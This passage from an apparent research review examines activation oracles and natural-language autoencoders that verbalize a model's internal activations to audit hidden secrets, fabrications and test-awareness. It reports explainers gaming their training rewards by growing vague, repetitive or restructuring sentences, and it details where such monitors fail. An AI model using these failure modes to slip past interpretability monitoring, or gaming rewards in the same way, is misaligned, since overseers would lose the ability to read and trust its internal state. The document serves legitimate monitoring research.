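| New questions and answers | From 0.244 to 0.310 |
| Predicting neighbouring tokens in the target's own reasoning instead of web text | From 0.244 to 0.274 |
| Activations from five adjacent layers instead of one | Gain of about 0.05 |
| Doubling the strength of the inserted activation | Small gain |
| All four | From 0.244 to 0.435 |

Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability "marginal". They see more practical benefit in answers that follow instructions and are more specific. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The new questions at first made the oracle invent more, which they attribute to it making more checkable claims. Its score for avoiding invention then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as they added the other changes.

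The AObench task closest to a test of dependence gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this task, but an oracle could also improve by recovering more of the surrounding text. They found that the oracle invented less, roughly in proportion, as they supplied activations from more positions. Those extra activations would help an oracle that recovers text as well as one that reads the target's state.

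They also trained a model on the same task as the oracle but gave it the preceding text in place of the activations, a baseline missing from their backtracking comparison. It did about as well as the oracle. They ran it only once, early in the project, and don't regard the result as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would still be useful for checking what a particular activation contains or for auditing a different model, but not for monitoring a model whose transcript is available.

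Giving an explainer more activations doesn't always help. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over windows of different widths before passing them to an NLA. With wider windows, the NLA's descriptions revealed a secret word less often, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. In another test, where Qwen3-8B had made up a fact after a tool failed, the descriptions hinted at the fabrication more often as the window widened, until it extended beyond the made-up passage.

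### Rewarding agreement with the text

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, split the explainer's job between two models. The first, called the inverter, tries to rewrite the source text from the activation at its last token. The second answers questions using only that rewrite. This is text inversion by design, with the advantage that anyone can read the intermediate text. To improve the inverter, they sampled eight rewrites of each text and scored them:

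reward = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × anchors

A judge scores the second model's answers to two questions, one about the main point (the gist score) and one about a specific fact (the detail score). The anchor score measures how well the names and numbers in the rewrite match those in the source. Preference training then makes the inverter more likely to produce a high-scoring rewrite than a low-scoring one.

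When a Qwen3-4B inverter was used to read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the average of its gist and detail scores rose from 0.389 to 0.472 after one round of preference training and to 0.624 after four. The best earlier explainer scored 0.492. Names and numbers became no more accurate. Their anchor score, measured in a separate comparison of rewards, was 0.232 before a round of this training and 0.228 after it. The rewrites also got longer, and the share made up largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6% over the four rounds.

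Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on 250 one-sentence patient summaries, a kind of text not used in its training. The last row shows how often the questions can be answered correctly without any text.

| | Invented a name (%) | Correct name (%) | Age within two years (%) | Correct sex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three explainers trained to answer questions | 87–99 | 1–9 | 32–39 | 99–100 |
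| Inverter before preference training | 6 | 0 | 49 | 96 |
| Inverter after preference training | 10 | 3 | 27 | 70 |
| No text | 0 | 0 | 20 | 70 |

Preference training didn't cause the large drop in invented names, since the inverter's rate was already 6% beforehand. The split between two models is a more likely cause, because the second model can output that the rewrite contains no name. After preference training, the method was no better at identifying a patient's sex than a model given no text, but its accuracy at identifying the patient's main complaint rose from 38% to 51%.

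Different inputs almost never produced identical rewrites, so the inverter was using the activations. But Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether preference training made it use them more. Their reward compares the rewrite with the source text, so a good guess can score as well as a good reading. Running the trained inverter on swapped activations would show how much of the gain depends on having the right activations.

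Bazzani and Mossing instead added a judge to the NLA's reconstruction reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four possible continuations and a group of descriptions of the same activation, then gave each description a score s from 1 to 9. The reward became

reward = reconstruction reward + β × (s − 5) / 4

with β set so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in reward. When they used the judge throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions grew vague. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

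The judge was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements but to penalize wrong details heavily, so leaving a detail out was safer than guessing. Leaving out the university's name also makes the description better if the activation doesn't hold it. But Bazzani and Mossing wanted to keep the specific claims, so they used the judge only for 50 more updates after the usual 500. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and vagueness, as rated by Opus, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

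The only clear loss was that the NLA mentioned injected concepts less often. An injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, so the judge may have penalized mentions of it as false claims. If so, the training made the descriptions agree more with the text and depend less on the rest of the activation. The judge also ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, so this training doesn't make claims such as "the model suspects a test" more reliable.

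### Rewarding dependence directly

The obvious alternative is to reward claims for being grounded. Dingeto tried this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward based on how much the reconstruction depended on each clause of a description. One version of the training kept the best-scoring descriptions and trained on those, and another used reinforcement learning. Both raised the score. Dingeto then repeated the claim-flipping audit at three thresholds:

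| Threshold | Original NLA, grounded claims (%) | Trained on best-scoring descriptions (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

All the differences are within the margin of error. Dingeto found that the verbalizer had raised its score by restructuring sentences. For example, if the verbalizer merges "The text is about Korea" and "It mentions Jungjong" into one clause, the clause can count as grounded even if the reconstruction needs only the part about Korea. The audit found no sign of improvement, though it could have missed a small one.

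Choosing among finished descriptions helped only a little, because few of them were accurate. When a judge picked the most accurate of five, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%.

Bauer and colleagues rewarded an oracle for answers that made a specific claim, added some insight, followed instructions, weren't clearly wrong, and changed when the activations came from a different context. The trained oracle did better on some tests and worse on others. They think the main obstacle was the judge, which couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones even with explicit criteria. Preference training was no easier, and often made the oracle collapse into repetitive answers.

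### A blind spot in the reconstruction score

Some true and useful information can't raise an NLA's reconstruction score at all, as Lek and colleagues show. In the released NLAs, the activation h and the reconstructor's estimate u both have length 1. The squared error is then

‖h − u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 h·u = 2 − 2 h·u

where h·u, the dot product, is largest when the two vectors point the same way. A description z normally fits many activations, and the reconstructor must return one estimate for all of them. If μ(z) is the mean of those activations, the average error is

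2 − 2 μ(z)·u

The best estimate points in the same direction as μ(z), which makes the dot product equal to the length of μ(z):

lowest possible error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The description affects this error only through the mean of the activations that fit it. A further detail that narrows down those activations without changing their mean doesn't help even a perfect reconstructor.

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), so the lowest possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out the last two. But the mean of the remaining two is also (0, 0), so the error is still 2, and the verbalizer gets no reward for halving the possibilities.

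Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description:

x = a·h + b·ε

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set the proportions of signal and noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and b is 0.6 times a. The noise might put x at a × (0.55, 0.5), which is nearly as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0). From x alone, the reconstructor should give (1, 0) a probability of about 51% and (0, 1) about 44%. If the description is "horizontal", the probability of (1, 0) rises above 95%. The description now improves the estimate, so it can earn a reward.

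The reward adds up the reconstructor's errors in estimating the noise over a wide range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²)

where ε̂ is the estimated noise. With an ideal reconstructor, the average improvement due to the description is approximately the information that it carries about the activation. For "horizontal" this is log 2 in natural units (nats), or one bit, as it should be for cutting four possibilities to two.

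Lek and colleagues trained NLAs both ways for three models. The figures below come from late in training.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted, standard / Flow-NLA (%) | Writing defects per description, standard / Flow-NLA | Questions about the text, standard / Flow-NLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 / 71.9 | 1.63 / 0.99 | 79.7 / 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 / 60.8 | 1.38 / 0.89 | 84.2 / 83.8 |
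| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 / 72.8 | 1.50 / 0.75 | 77.5 / 78.4 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims than those from standard training and were about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, whereas it rose under standard training.

It's less clear that the derivation explains the improvement. If the new reward drew more information out of the activations, the descriptions should be better at distinguishing similar texts. Lek and colleagues tested this by swapping the descriptions of two closely related texts. Flow-NLA did about as well as the standard method on Apertus and slightly worse on Qwen and Gemma. The two methods also differed in other ways. For example, Flow-NLA scored descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors, which could have made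 training steadier. Lek and colleagues say such differences limit what they can attribute to the objective.

The new reward doesn't favor true wording either. If a verbalizer consistently swapped "Danish" and "Norwegian", as in Denamganaï's proof, each description would fit the same set of activations as before, and the verbalizer would earn the same reward with an ideal reconstructor. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that claims are supported or that they describe the target's computation.

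### Training the target model instead

If a detail has faded from the activation, no explainer can read it. Dingeto's method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), therefore trains the target model to keep chosen facts readable. During the target's training, a small linear predictor tries to read those facts from a middle layer, and its error counts against the target:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictor's error

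The weight w sets how much readability matters. In the artificial world of stories, weighting readability raised the language-modelling loss by 0.001 nats. NLAs trained afterwards on the new target stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and their reconstructions depended on those claims. The private codes disappeared in all five runs.

For Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, Dingeto chose facts about which of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text. The penalty was 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero, but it rose to between 0.14 and 0.20 nats with 512 words.

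| Result on Pythia-160M, 64 words | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe detects whether a word appeared (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by the NLA that are true (%) | 6 | 44 |
| Words stated by the NLA that are grounded, at a threshold of 0.05 (%) | 29 | 65 |

Truth and grounding rose together here, and the two NLAs were trained the same way except that they read activations from different target models, so better guessing probably doesn't explain the improvement. Of these remedies, only RECAP has good evidence that more of the true claims come from the activation.

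But over half of the words the NLA stated were still false, while the probe, when set to find the same share of the words, was right about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried a larger explainer, a direct reward for truth and several other changes, and none closed this gap. The probe can, however, be used to check the NLA's claims. It ranked the true ones above the false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the ordinary model.

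RECAP requires someone to choose the facts in advance, so it can't target secrets that an auditor doesn't yet suspect. For words outside the chosen list, the RECAP probe was no better at catching false claims than the ordinary probe. The readability also faded with further training. After 250 steps without the predictor, the probe's AUC on one group of words had fallen from 0.98 to 0.83, though applying the predictor at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. On Pythia, the chosen facts were about the input, so RECAP made the text easier to recover without revealing anything about the model's beliefs. Altering these activations barely changed Pythia's behaviour.

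### Knowing when to believe an answer

An explainer that still invents things would be safer to use if it indicated which answers to doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of getting a confidence score from an oracle. It tests four oracles, built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on Taboo models with 20 possible secret words. As in the earlier Taboo experiments, an oracle could not do well on this task through text inversion or by always guessing the same word.

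The table shows the range of AUC and calibration error across the four oracles. AUC shows whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is 0 if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

| Source of the confidence score | AUC | Calibration error |
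|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word in the oracle's answer | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for its confidence | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Relative probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

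The confidence numbers that oracles write are not a useful guide to whether they are right. The oracle built on Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one built on Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. The probabilities that the oracles assigned to the confidence labels were more informative, so the oracles had some information about their own reliability that was missing from the numbers they wrote.

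Scoring the candidate words gave the best ranking on all four oracles and raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. Most of the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates. They were words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word still had the highest probability among the 20 candidates, so an oracle can read the word without stating it.

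When an auditor is looking for an unknown motive and has no list of candidates, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling 20 answers and checking the most consistent ones first. Five examples with known secrets are enough to adjust the randomness of the sampling so that the agreement rate can be read as a probability. Bauer and colleagues used agreement between samples as a filter. Their oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time, but 94.3% when at least eight of ten samples agreed. Only 19.4% of the cases passed.

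Agreement worked well here partly because the wrong answers varied. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle kept answering "the number 10" whatever the arithmetic problem was, so agreement among samples would have made that answer look trustworthy. The failing oracles in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment were also confident in the wrong word. An auditor could guard against this by sampling answers to the same question with activations from an unrelated text. If the oracle gives the same answer just as consistently, its confidence doesn't come from the activation.
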